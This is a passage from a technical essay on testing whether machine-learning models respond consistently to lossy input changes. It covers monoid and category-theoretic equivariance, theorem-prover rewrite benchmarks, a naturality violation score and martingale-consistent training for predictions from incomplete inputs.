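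In *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries*, Portilheiro (2022) found a different limit of semigroup networks. They can have symmetries that nobody intended. For example, if a layer compares only levels of a stack that differ by factors of four, but the stack also contains the factors of two in between, the layer is equivariant to halving as well as quartering. It therefore cannot represent a function that is equivariant to quartering but not to halving. This problem also disappears if the signal is defined only on the monoid itself.

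His main theorem concerns systems that try to learn the symmetries from data. It applies when every network built for one set of changes is also equivariant to others. Under some technical conditions, if the symmetries can be identified from the functions, these networks cannot learn every learnable equivariant function together with its symmetries. He also reviews results on which equivariant functions networks can approximate. These results all concern groups, so they don't guarantee that a network can approximate functions equivariant to masks or blurs.

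### What should the change do to the output?

The main difficulty in testing whether f(m·x) = m·f(x) is that the right-hand side requires a rule for changing the output, and there may not be one. The left-hand side only requires changing the input and running the model.

Let f be a model and t a change to its input. A rule t′ turns the model's original answer into its answer after the change if f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) for every input x. Such a rule exists exactly when any two inputs that get the same answer before the change also get the same answer after it. In symbols, f(x) = f(x′) must imply f(t(x)) = f(t(x′)).

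If t′ exists, equal answers stay equal, because f(x) = f(x′) implies f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) = t′(f(x′)) = f(t(x′)). Conversely, suppose that equal answers stay equal. For each answer y, we can pick any input x with f(x) = y and define t′(y) as f(t(x)). Every other choice of x gives the same result, so t′ is well defined. If the condition holds for every change in a monoid, applying n′ and then m′ gives the same result as applying (mn)′, since m′(n′(f(x))) = m′(f(n·x)) = f(m·(n·x)) = (mn)′(f(x)).

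*Transformation Coding* (2022) proves a version of this for groups. The visibility condition, a related result in *Equivariant Neural Networks for Indirect Measurements* (2023), concerns instruments such as scanners that record an object indirectly. For example, a camera might see only the left half of a scene. Two scenes that differ only on the right produce the same picture, but sliding both scenes to the left brings the difference into view. No rule could therefore predict the picture after the slide from the picture before it.

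Hard labels, meaning single answers such as "dog", usually violate the condition. Suppose a classifier correctly answers "dog" for two photographs, one with a dog on the left and one with a dog on the right. After a mask covers the left half of each, it answers "no dog" for the first and "dog" for the second. The rule t′ would have to turn "dog" into both "no dog" and "dog".

Ideal probabilities don't solve the problem. Suppose each half of a photograph contains a dog with probability 0.5, independently of the other half, and the question is whether there is a dog anywhere. An ideal model gives these probabilities of "yes":

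| Photograph | Full image | Left half masked |
|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dog on the left only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog on the right only | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on both sides | 1 | 1 |

With the left half masked and no dog on the right, the chance of a hidden dog is 0.5. So t′ would have to turn a probability of 1 into 0.5 for one photograph and 1 for another. The model's answers are perfect, and yet they are not equivariant to the mask under any rule at all. The same thing happens whenever two inputs support an answer equally well but keep their evidence in different places. Rotations don't cause this trouble for an ideal dog classifier, because a dog turned on its side is still a dog. (The masked answer of 0.5 is the average of 0 and 1, the two full answers it could have come from, and a later section builds a weaker standard on that fact.)

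A more detailed output can restore the condition. If the model reports a separate probability for each half, masking the left half always replaces the first number with 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. But the condition becomes useless when the output is so detailed that the input can be recovered from it. As Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) observe in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, a matching rule must then exist, because one can recover the input, change it and run the model again. For example, a program that gives every photograph a unique random serial number would count as equivariant to every possible change.

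A useful test therefore has to specify the output rule in advance, or at least require it to be simple. For example, the U-Net's enlargement step works by copying, which loses nothing, so some matching rule exists, but that rule isn't the ordinary shrinking the designers wanted.

### Building equivariance and testing for it

Most of this research builds new architectures, and little of it tests finished models. Designers can choose outputs that fit the algebra. Worrall and Welling did this by giving every layer a stack of levels to shift along. Someone testing an existing chatbot or image classifier has to work with the outputs it already produces.

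The closest thing to a test of a trained model in this line of work is the consistency score that Sangalli and colleagues used for their U-Net. The score is the probability that a pixel gets the same label whether the image is shrunk before or after labelling. It works on any model that labels pixels, because shrinking the image should shrink the map of labels.

Researchers have measured equivariance in trained networks more often for changes that can be undone than for changes that cannot. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) reports that small networks trained on photographs matched left-right mirroring more closely than up-down mirroring in every case. Networks trained to reproduce their input were partly equivariant to up-down mirroring even without being trained for it. Repeating either kind of mirroring restores the original image, so these measurements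 don't test how networks respond to lossy changes.

*Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) trains image features to change coherently under transformations that need not form a group or any other algebraic structure, and it accepts approximate equivariance. This allows crops and elastic distortions, but it gives testers no fixed rule for what the output should become.

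## What does category theory add?

The changes in a monoid all act on the same set of inputs, so any of them can follow any other. Many lossy changes can't be combined so freely. Suppose one program translates letters from French into English, and another summarises long English letters. It makes sense to translate a letter and then summarise it, but not to feed the English summary back into the translator.

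A tester could fit both into one monoid by putting all texts in a single set and defining the translator to leave non-French texts unchanged. But the monoid would then include combinations that nobody runs, such as translating twice, and the tester would need an expected answer for each. Category theory, a branch of algebra, avoids this by specifying which changes can follow which.

### Objects, arrows and naturality

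A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C. Combination is associative, as in a monoid, and each object has an identity arrow, which does nothing. An arrow need not have a reverse. In the example above, the objects are French letters, English letters and English summaries. Translation is an arrow from French letters to English letters, summarising is an arrow from English letters to English summaries, and they combine into an arrow from French letters to English summaries.

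Like the elements of a monoid, arrows are only labels until something gives them effects. A functor does this by assigning a set to each object and a function to each arrow. It must assign each identity arrow the function that changes nothing, and each combined arrow the function that applies its steps in order. A consistency test needs two functors on the same category. The first describes the input letters and what the translator and summariser do to them. The second describes the possible answers for each kind of letter and how each change should affect them.

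A natural transformation links the two functors. It consists of one function for each object, so the model becomes a family of functions f_A, f_B and so on. For an arrow from A to B, let t be its effect on inputs and t′ its effect on answers. The condition, called naturality, is

f_B(t(x)) = t′(f_A(x)) for every arrow and every x in A.

This is the equivariance equation with subscripts. The subscripts are useful because the answers before and after the change can be of different types. Suppose the question is which blood thinner a letter prescribes, and at what dose. For translation, t′ turns a French answer into its English equivalent. For a summariser that always keeps drug names and drops doses, t′ keeps the drug and replaces the dose with "not stated". A model that answers "warfarin, 5 mg" from the full letter satisfies the condition if it answers "warfarin, dose not stated" from the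 summary, but not if it still answers "5 mg".

A monoid is a category with one object. Every arrow starts and ends at that object, so any arrow can follow any other. In this case, a functor to sets is a monoid action, and naturality is equivariance. If every arrow also has an inverse, the category is a group. Categories therefore have the same problem with outputs that monoids had, because a suitable rule t′ may not exist. For example, if the summariser drops the dose from some letters and keeps it in others, no single rule gives the right result for "5 mg".

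A tester still needs to check only the basic arrows, because naturality for these implies naturality for their compositions. For example, naturality for translation t and for summarisation s implies f_C(s(t(x))) = s′(t′(f_A(x))). Because each arrow has a fixed starting point, a category can also include changes that make sense for only some inputs, such as deleting the third paragraph of a document that has at least three.

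### Networks built on categories

Much of the research that joins categories to neural networks concerns how to design the networks. In *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, Maruyama (2025) requires each layer to be a natural transformation, so a stack of layers is one too. At each object, a linear layer, called a category convolution, moves the data along every available arrow, multiplies each result by a matrix of learned weights and adds up the products. Worrall and Welling's correlation, which applies a filter to every blurred and shrunken version of an image, follows a similar pattern with a single object. Maruyama adds a condition on the weights that makes the results at different objects fit together.

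Networks also need nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero. This was harmless in Worrall and Welling's network because their changes only moved numbers around in the stack. But if an arrow mixes numbers, the result can depend on which step comes first. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, which has no negative to replace, but replacing the −1 with zero first gives an average of 1.5. Maruyama's layers instead multiply a whole list of numbers by a single factor, chosen so that the arrow doesn't alter the factor. Since the arrows act linearly on these lists, multiplying before or after the change gives the same result.

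His main theorem concerns what such networks can represent. Given any continuous natural transformation, a finite number of objects, a compact set of inputs for each object, and a tolerance, some finite network of this kind matches the transformation to within the tolerance on all those inputs. A compact set is, roughly, one that a finite number of examples can cover to any desired accuracy. The design rule therefore excludes only functions that violate naturality. Like similar theorems for ordinary networks, this one does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

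One of the theorem's technical assumptions matters for lossy changes. There must be a way to merge the outputs obtained along different arrows into one natural output, without altering outputs that were already natural. For a group of rotations, one can rotate every output back and average the results. A lossy change can't be undone, so the outputs have to be merged differently.

Any function G that gives each pixel a number can be turned into one that is exactly equivariant to a single mask, where masking an output means setting the hidden pixels' numbers to zero. The new function runs G on the photograph and on its masked copy. It gives each visible pixel the number from the masked copy, and each hidden pixel the photograph's number minus the masked copy's. If the photograph was already masked, the two runs are identical, so the hidden pixels get zero and the visible ones get the same numbers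 they would get from the complete photograph, as equivariance requires. However, nothing under the mask can influence the new function's output outside it, even when the photograph is complete.

Researchers have to determine separately for each category whether a suitable merging rule exists. Maruyama lists monoids among his examples, with sequences in time as their typical data, but he derives separate theorems only for groups, ordered sets, graphs and some close relatives. Maruyama (2026) takes the ordered case further in *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, although the symmetries acting on the ordered sets again form a group.

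Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) proposed a different generalisation in *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. It starts from monoid actions. A monoid action takes a pair (m, x), where m is a change not yet applied to the input x, and returns the result m·x. It obeys two rules. The "do nothing" change leaves x as it is, and applying two changes in turn gives the same result as applying their combination. A monad is a general recipe for building such unevaluated expressions and flattening nested ones, and an algebra for the monad is a way of evaluating them that obeys the two rules. Equivariant networks are then maps that preserve the algebra.

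With category theory, the same definition also covers other recipes. One recipe builds lists, and carrying out a list means combining its items, for example by adding numbers or joining passages of text. A function that counts words preserves this structure because the count for a joined text is the sum of the counts for its parts. The definition doesn't require inverses, so it covers lossy changes. But it is a framework for designing architectures, and testing a finished model still requires a set of changes and an expected output for each.

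### Theorem provers and lossy proof steps

Formal mathematics can supply both. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It converts a statement into a proof state, which lists the assumptions and the goal. A tactic is a command that transforms the state, and a proof is a sequence of tactics that leaves nothing to prove. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) defines rewriting categories, whose objects are Lean statements and whose arrows are sequences of tactics that turn one statement into another.

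Some of these arrows lose information. In their example, a tactic replaces x > 1 with x > 0. Suppose x > 1 is an assumption and the goal is to prove that x² > x. The original statement is true, but the new one fails for x = 1. In general, if a tactic t turns statement T into T′, putting t in front of a proof of T′ gives a proof of T. An arrow back from T′ to T would likewise turn a proof of T into a proof of T′. No such arrow exists here, because it would give a proof of a false statement.

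Olejniczak and colleagues call two statements equivalent if there are arrows both ways between them. Their first requirement, success invariance, is that a prover should have the same chance of proving equivalent statements. The requirement rightly does not apply to statements connected only by a one-way arrow. A prover can never prove the false statement about x > 0, so requiring equal chances would mean it could never prove the true one about x > 1 either.

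Their other requirement, proof equivariance, does apply to lossy arrows. The provers in question are language models that assign a probability to every possible proof. Take all the proofs of T that begin with t, and remove t from each. What remains should occur with the same probabilities as the model's proofs of T′:

p(u | T′) = p(t then u | T) / p(t | T),

where p(t | T) is the total probability of proofs of T that begin with t. If the model begins 20% of its proofs of T with t, and 5% of its proofs are t followed by u, then it should produce u for T′ 25% of the time.

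The right-hand side is the output rule t′, which is itself lossy because it discards every proof that begins differently. Monoid-based tests often lacked such a rule. Here it follows from how proofs combine in Lean, so the tester doesn't have to invent one.

A prover that samples one tactic at a time, applies it and continues satisfies proof equivariance automatically. Its only input is the current state, so it behaves the same way whether it started at T′ or reached T′ from T. In the formula, the probabilities of the steps in t appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Adding a search with a limited budget breaks equivariance, because the search may reach a state and never explore it further.

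Even exact proof equivariance does not guarantee success invariance. It makes the success rate on T′ equal to the success rate among proofs of T that begin with t, but the model may succeed much more often when it begins a proof of T differently.

Many leading provers write the whole proof in one pass from the text of the statement. Olejniczak and colleagues conclude that these provers satisfy neither requirement, though their experiments measure only success invariance. Because a language model writes from left to right, a tester could also measure proof equivariance by giving it the statement T with the step t already written, letting it continue, and comparing the continuations with its proofs of T′. After a lossy step, the assumption x > 1 is still in the model's input, although Lean no longer has it. The comparison would show whether the model continues from what remains after the step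 or still uses the lost assumption.

### What rewriting does to success rates

To measure success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level math problems. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 new versions of each problem and rename the variables in some of them. In one problem, S contains the positive whole numbers x for which x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and the task is to prove that S has two members. A rewritten version uses (x + 2)² < 20 instead and swaps the two sides of the final equation.

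The researchers removed by hand any version that had become much simpler or needlessly complicated, for example by writing 1 as the factorial of 0. They also required Lean proofs that each version and the original imply each other. This left 5,726 statements from more than 7,500 candidates. Every rewrite therefore has arrows both ways, so the benchmark tests how provers respond to relabelling rather than to lost information. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the provers tested, also supplied some of the equivalence proofs, which may have favoured rewrites that it handles well.

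The main experiment used three small, openly available provers. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Prover and half of the benchmark | Original wording | One random rewrite | Eight verified rewrites | Original plus seven new rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, validation | 64.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, test | 57.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
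| Goedel-Prover-DPO, validation | 64.3 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO, test | 59.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, validation | 79.5 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, test | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 |

Replacing the original wording with a random rewrite lowered every prover's success rate by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points, on both the validation and test problems and at every number of attempts. The largest drop was DeepSeek-Prover-V2's on the validation problems with eight attempts, from 78.4% to 71.1%. Its drop on the test problems was only 2.0 points. Developers use validation problems to choose between versions of a model, and Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depends on surface patterns that these choices favoured.

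These averages understate the inconsistency because some rewrites help. In several cases DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original but solved a rewrite in 8, or even all, of 16 attempts. If both wordings had the same true success rate, the chance of 0 out of 64 followed by 16 out of 16 would be below one in 10¹⁷, whatever that rate was.

Provers that reason at length before writing the proof were less sensitive to the rewrites, but still affected. On the test problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 58.9% to 56.0% with one attempt, and from 77.5% to 76.7% with 32. The stronger systems of late 2026 may do better. The test can only detect failures of invariance, because a prover that handles these rewrites might fail on others that the benchmark doesn't include.

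The last two columns of the table show a partial repair. The ensemble divides the 64 attempts among eight wordings instead of making them all at one. If any attempt succeeds, the arrow from the original statement to the rewrite turns the result into a proof of the original, which Lean checks. Suppose a prover solves one of two wordings with probability 0.8 per attempt and never solves the other. It succeeds 48% of the time if it makes two attempts at one wording chosen at random, and 80% of the time if it makes one attempt at each.

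Olejniczak and colleagues prove that spreading the attempts more widely across the wordings never lowers the expected success rate if no wording is favoured in advance. In practice, the original wording is often favoured. The ensembles never beat it for Goedel-Prover-SFT but usually did for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The largest gain was on a set of transformed inequalities from another benchmark, Ineq-Comp, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate with 64 attempts rose from 37.3% to 45.5%. On the untransformed inequalities, its success rate fell from 66.7% to 64.7%.

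Olejniczak and colleagues also prove that the ensemble becomes exactly invariant as the numbers of rewrites and of attempts at each grow without limit. This is a modest result, because in the limit the chance of success is 1 if the prover has any chance of success on any reachable rewrite, and 0 otherwise. Repeated attempts at the original wording also approach certainty if each has some chance of success, as they acknowledge, so the ensemble's practical benefit comes when the number of attempts is limited.

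The repair also depends on Lean to check whether a proof is correct. If a chatbot gives different answers to eight wordings of a medical question, there is no such checker to identify the right answer.

### A score for violations of naturality

Success invariance compares rates, but naturality is an equation between outputs, and a tester needs to know how badly a model breaks it. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) proposes a Naturality Violation Score, developed to compare human brains with image-recognition networks. Switching from one picture to another, such as from a tool to an animal, changes both brain activity and the network's internal activity. A fitted translator converts brain activity into network activity. If the brain and network treat the switch alike, translating the change in brain activity should give the change in network activity.

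The score divides the average gap between the brain's and the network's responses to the same change by the average gap after shuffling, which pairs the brain's response to one change with the network's response to another. Kamitani calculates this ratio in both directions, from brain to network and from network to brain, and averages the two. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means agreement no better than for mismatched pairs.

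He first tried the score on simulated data. Each stimulus had five properties: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. The simulated brain recorded all five. One simulated network kept only the two positions, and another kept only size, orientation and colour. Canonical correlation, a standard measure of overall similarity, gave both networks 0.99. The violation score, calculated separately for each property, was 0.02 for the properties that a network kept and 0.56 or 0.57 for those it lost.

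Another network, which preserved none of the five properties, scored between 0.57 and 0.59, although chance is supposed to give 1.0. A score well below 1 is therefore weak evidence of shared structure unless it is also well below the score of a control known to share none. This makes the results on real data harder to interpret. With brain scans from five people and three networks, the average score was 0.39 for changes between living and non-living things, and between 0.52 and 0.72 for five other kinds of change.

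None of this tests a model under lossy changes, but the baseline would be useful for such a test. A tester could divide the average distance between f_B(t(x)) and t′(f_A(x)) by the same average with the original inputs shuffled. Suppose two models both have an average gap of 0.10 in probability. If shuffling raises the first model's gap to 0.40, its score is 0.25, and its answers follow the inputs closely. If shuffling raises the second model's gap only to 0.12, its score is 0.83, and most of its apparent consistency comes from giving similar answers to everything. If a model always gives the same answer and the output rule t′ leaves that answer unchanged, both averages are zero and the score is undefined, whereas the raw gap would suggest perfect consistency.

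Kamitani's score compares changes in activity rather than activity itself, so constant offsets largely cancel, which is useful for brain scans. When he added a different offset to the simulated brain data in each recording session, a standard similarity measure fell from 1.00 to 0.29, while his score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. A consistency test for AI models should not copy this feature, because a model that is 0.2 too confident on every summary also has a constant offset, and the test ought to detect it.

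### How errors add when changes are combined

When naturality holds only approximately for each of two changes, the errors combine predictably. Let d measure the distance between two answers, such as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the two sides of the naturality equation differ by at most e1 for translation t and at most e2 for summarisation s. Let L2 be the largest factor by which the second output rule, s′, can stretch a distance, so that d(s′(y), s′(z)) is at most L2·d(y, z) for any answers y and z.

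Comparing both sides of the combined equation with the intermediate answer s′(f_B(t(x))) gives

d(f_C(s(t(x))), s′(t′(f_A(x))))
≤ d(f_C(s(t(x))), s′(f_B(t(x)))) + d(s′(f_B(t(x))), s′(t′(f_A(x))))
≤ e2 + L2·e1.

The first distance is the model's error on the summarising step. The second is its error on the translating step after s′ has acted on it. With e1 = 0.03, e2 = 0.05 and L2 = 1, the model's answer from the translated summary is within 0.08 of the expected one.

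For n changes that each have error e and stretching factor L, the same argument gives a limit of e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With ten changes and an error of 0.01 each, the limit is 0.10 if L is 1 and just under 0.02 if L is 0.5. If L is 2, the limit is 10.23, which is useless for probabilities, since they can't differ by more than 1.

An output rule that moves every probability halfway towards 0.5 has L = 0.5, so lossy changes that should make a model less confident tend to dampen earlier errors. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can amplify them, because 0.499 may become "no" while 0.501 becomes "yes". Two probabilities that get different answers can be as close as one likes, so no finite L covers every case. A tester who wants to predict how a chain behaves from its links should therefore record probabilities.

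Testers usually measure average errors rather than the largest possible ones. The bound also holds for averages, but only if e2 is the average error on letters that have been through the translator. An average over letters originally written in English could be much lower, because translated text has quirks of its own. Errors can also cancel, so the chain's actual error may be smaller than the bound.

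### Do real summarisers and translators obey the laws?

One objection to using category theory is that real summarisers and translators don't form a category in any useful sense. Summarising a letter to 200 words and then to 100 rarely gives the same text as summarising it to 100 directly. Asking for a summary of at most 100 words may change a text of only 80, so the "do nothing" law fails too. A language model that samples its words may not give the same summary twice. Kamitani faces a similar problem. He fits his maps without requiring them to combine correctly, and he describes naturality as an analogy that guides the measurement rather than a law the maps satisfy.

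The objection is right about the texts, but it depends on which processes count as the same arrow. If an arrow is a list of the operations someone ran, then combining arrows means writing one list after another, and the laws hold by definition. "To 200 words, then to 100" is then a different arrow from "to 100 words". Olejniczak and colleagues likewise treat different sequences of tactics as different arrows, even if their effects are identical. The tester can also handle randomness, either by saving each generated text and reusing it or by letting an arrow lead from a text to a probability for each possible result. Arrows of the second kind combine by summing probabilities over all the possible texts in between.

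The tester can no longer swap one route for another without checking. Suppose someone wants to use results for "translate, then summarise" to predict a model's behaviour on summaries written directly from the French. Let c be the largest difference between the model's answers to the two kinds of summary, which measures how far the law fails. The prediction's error is then at most c + e2 + L2·e1, and the tester can estimate c by running both routes on a sample of letters.

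A more serious difficulty is that arrows in both directions guarantee that two statements are equivalent in Lean, but they don't guarantee this for ordinary texts. In Lean, each arrow turns proofs of one statement into proofs of the other, so if either statement is provable, both are. For ordinary texts, suppose there is an arrow from one sentence to another whenever a translator might turn the first into the second. A round trip through Turkish can turn "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor", or the reverse. The two English sentences then have arrows both ways, but a model should not give the same answer for both when asked about the doctor's sex.

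A tester can restore some of that guarantee by drawing an arrow from one text to another only if everything in the second follows from the first. A text and its faithful paraphrase then have arrows in both directions, a faithful summary has an arrow from the original but none back, and a summary with an invented detail has no arrow from the original. Someone has to judge whether one text follows from another, since proof checkers can't do this for ordinary prose. But the judgement concerns the texts rather than the model, so the tester can make it before seeing any of the model's answers.

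This choice also makes it possible to check one-way arrows without an output rule. Any claim that follows from a faithful summary also follows from the full letter, just as a proof still works under stronger assumptions. So if a model answers that the summary establishes the patient takes warfarin, it should give the same answer for the letter. The reverse need not hold, since the summary may leave the drug out.

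The check works only for conclusions that further facts cannot overturn. If a faithful summary omits the blood thinner, a model may reasonably answer from the summary that aspirin is probably safe and from the full letter that it isn't.

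## What should a model answer after information has been lost?

More facts can change most answers, so a model's answer from a summary need not match its answer from the full letter, and often no fixed rule converts one into the other. But probability theory determines how confident the model should be when it has only the summary.

### Averaging over the possible originals

Let Y be the answer to a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Let m(x) be the best prediction from an input x, which is the probability of yes given everything in x. Now suppose someone sees only a degraded input s. It could have come from several originals, x₁, x₂ and so on, and given s these have probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. If the original was x₁, the probability of yes is m(x₁), so overall

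m(s) = w₁m(x₁) + w₂m(x₂) + … = E[m(X) | t(X) = s].

The best prediction from a degraded input is therefore the average of the best predictions from the originals that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each original is. This assumes only that the change t adds no information about Y that the original lacked.

A model f has martingale consistency if its own answers obey the same equation, f(s) = E[f(X) | t(X) = s]. (A martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current one.)

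A 3 and an 8 can look identical when a mask covers their left halves. A model that reads digits well gives "3" a probability of 1 for the full 3 and 0 for the full 8. Exact invariance would force it to give the same answer for both full digits, but martingale consistency lets it be certain of each. If the two digits are equally common, it should answer 0.5 for the masked picture. A model that answers 0.9 is off by 0.4, so its squared violation is 0.16.

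That violation equals the model's loss in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 always scores 0.25. Answering 0.9 scores 0.01 when the digit is a 3 and 0.81 when it is an 8. If the two digits are equally common, that averages 0.41, which is 0.16 worse than answering 0.5. If 3s were nine times as common as 8s, 0.9 would be exactly right, so a tester needs to know how common the possible originals are.

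The equation also covers the half-masked dog photographs, which had no output rule. The tester can work out what the answer to a masked photograph should be by averaging the answers to all the possible full versions of it, but not from the answer to just one.

Invariance is the special case in which the change loses nothing relevant to the question. If every original that could have produced s has the same best answer, the average is that answer, so m(t(x)) = m(x). Conversely, if m(t(x)) = m(x) for every x, then t merges only originals that have the same best answer. The next section covers how to tell whether a change meets this condition.

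Losing information can correctly raise a model's confidence in an individual answer. Suppose ten equally likely letters lead to the same summary. Nine make it practically certain that aspirin is safe, and the tenth mentions an old stomach bleed that lowers the probability to 0.5. The right answer from the summary is 0.95, so the model's confidence for the tenth patient should rise from 0.5 to 0.95. A test that requires confidence to fall on every item would penalise this. On average, however, an ideal model's confidence in its preferred answer can't rise when information is lost.

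The model should also average its predictions over the possible values of a missing input, rather than average the values and predict from the result. Suppose a patient's missing potassium reading is equally likely to be dangerously low or dangerously high. The average reading is normal, so a model that fills the gap with it will predict that the patient is fine. If the model instead makes a prediction for each possible reading and averages the two, it will predict that the patient is in danger. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) shows that filling gaps with their expected values is not optimal in general, even if the model then applies the ideal predictor for complete data. A sufficiently flexible model can compensate if it trains on the filled-in data, because it can learn a different function for that data.

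### Training for martingale consistency

*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) turns this equation into a training method. Self-supervised learning trains a network on data without human labels, for instance by having it fill in missing parts. The paper's motivating example is a model that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within 24 hours. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.30 from vital signs alone. Laboratory results may raise or lower this prediction a lot for a particular patient, but the new predictions should average 0.30 over all the results that could follow these vital signs. If they average 0.45, the model was underestimating the risk before the results arrived.

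Their penalty is (u − μ)², where u is the model's answer from a partial input and μ is its average answer from the completed inputs. The average is hard to compute because it covers every possible completion, so the researchers train a second network, an imputer, to fill in the missing parts at random in plausible ways.

If we compute (u − v)² from one random completion with answer v, the result exceeds the true penalty on average by the variance of v. For the masked digit, a perfect model answers u = 0.5 and v is either 0 or 1, so (u − v)² is always 0.25 although the true violation is zero. Training on this quantity would reward a model for making its answers to complete inputs more alike, which pushes it back towards invariance.

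Gögl and colleagues instead draw two independent completions, with answers v₁ and v₂, and compute (u − v₁)(u − v₂). Multiplying out gives u² − uv₂ − uv₁ + v₁v₂. Both v₁ and v₂ average μ, and because they are independent, their product averages μ². The expression therefore averages u² − 2uμ + μ², which is (u − μ)². For the perfect digit reader, the product is 0.25 when the completions agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages zero. For the model that answers 0.9, the product is 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.81 a quarter of the time and −0.09 the other half, which averages the correct 0.16. A single estimate can be negative, so only the average is meaningful. The estimate also depends on the quality of the imputer, since one that draws too many 3s would make the overconfident model look consistent.

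The clearest results come from simulated time series in which the network sees only the beginning of each sequence and must choose among five classes. Across five levels of completeness between 5% and 80%, the penalty raised average accuracy from 0.320 to 0.419. Adding the imputer without the penalty gave 0.333. A variant that applies the penalty to the network's internal representation reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 0.26 to 0.04.

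On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network saw only some patches of each image. Accuracy rose from 0.311 to 0.383 with the penalty and to about 0.353 with the imputer alone. On STL-10, another image collection, the imputer alone did better, reaching 0.324 compared with 0.311 with the penalty. In the basic design, the ordinary prediction loss uses only complete inputs, so some of the improvement with the penalty may come simply from training on incomplete ones. Gögl and colleagues also tested data on 17 groups of cancer patients, many of whom really lacked some measurements. Versions with the penalty predicted survival better than the original model in 8 to 13 groups, and the imputer alone did so in 6.

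The time-series results suggest that the penalty can lower accuracy on complete sequences. The plain network was on average about 0.39 less accurate on incomplete sequences than on complete ones, while the variant with the internal penalty was only about 0.02 less accurate. Adding these gaps to the average accuracies on incomplete sequences, 0.320 and 0.414, implies accuracies on complete sequences of about 0.71 and 0.43, if both sets of figures use the same classifier. The second network's gap would then be small partly because it gained little from having complete data. Gögl and colleagues also solve a simple linear case exactly, in which a heavier penalty makes the model rely less on correlated extra measurements, until it ignores them.

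### A constant model passes

The test for martingale consistency compares a model's answers only with each other, so a tester must also measure accuracy. A model that always answers 0.7 is perfectly consistent, because the average of any number of 0.7s is 0.7. Adding the same amount to every answer doesn't change the penalty. A digit reader that mistakes every 3 for an 8 and every 8 for a 3 also passes, provided it answers 0.5 for the masked picture.

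Gögl and colleagues proved an inequality that relates the two measurements. If R is the model's mean squared distance from the best predictions on full inputs, and V is its mean squared martingale violation, then its mean squared distance from the best predictions on degraded inputs is at most 2V + 2R. With R = 0.01 and V = 0.02, the limit is 0.06. For the constant model, V is zero but R is large, so the inequality guarantees little.

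Another safeguard is to check that the model responds when relevant evidence disappears. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) applies this check to a measure of language models' uncertainty, because a constant output would look perfectly stable. Withholding evidence raised the measure's error by 0.173 and 0.200 in the paper's two comparisons.

### Do language models' probabilities fit together?

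Researchers have tested language models for related kinds of coherence, but mostly by adding something to the input. The test closest to the equation above is in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026). In one example, three newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table lists how often each has been right. These records imply a probability of 0.258 that one paper, the Gazette, is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

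Potash asked seven recent models for each of these numbers in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. He compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1, these gaps were 0.08 and 0.12. The other five models' gaps ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on that scale. Gaps were close to zero when the records contained every number, and often larger when the records included phrases such as "most sources are careful" or linked several claims.

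He repeated some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between direct and calculated answers, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, but many of Gemini's persisted, so asking Gemini again would not remove them. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because at least one of two conflicting estimates of the same probability must be wrong. Replacing the direct answer with the calculated one would not have reliably improved accuracy, since the calculated one was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases.

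Potash added a sentence to each of two versions of the prompt, saying that a reliable check had found the Gazette careful in one version and careless in the other. He removed nothing from the records, but deleting the added sentence would be a lossy change because it makes the two versions identical. His equation is martingale consistency for that deletion, with weights taken from the model itself. The results are encouraging for the two best models, although a missing sentence about a known alternative is much simpler than a bad summary.

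The Martingale Score, from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measures whether a model's change of mind is predictable. A judge model reads the tested model's output and rates its belief between 0 and 1, before and after further reasoning. The score is the slope M in the regression

change in belief = M × (earlier belief) + constant.

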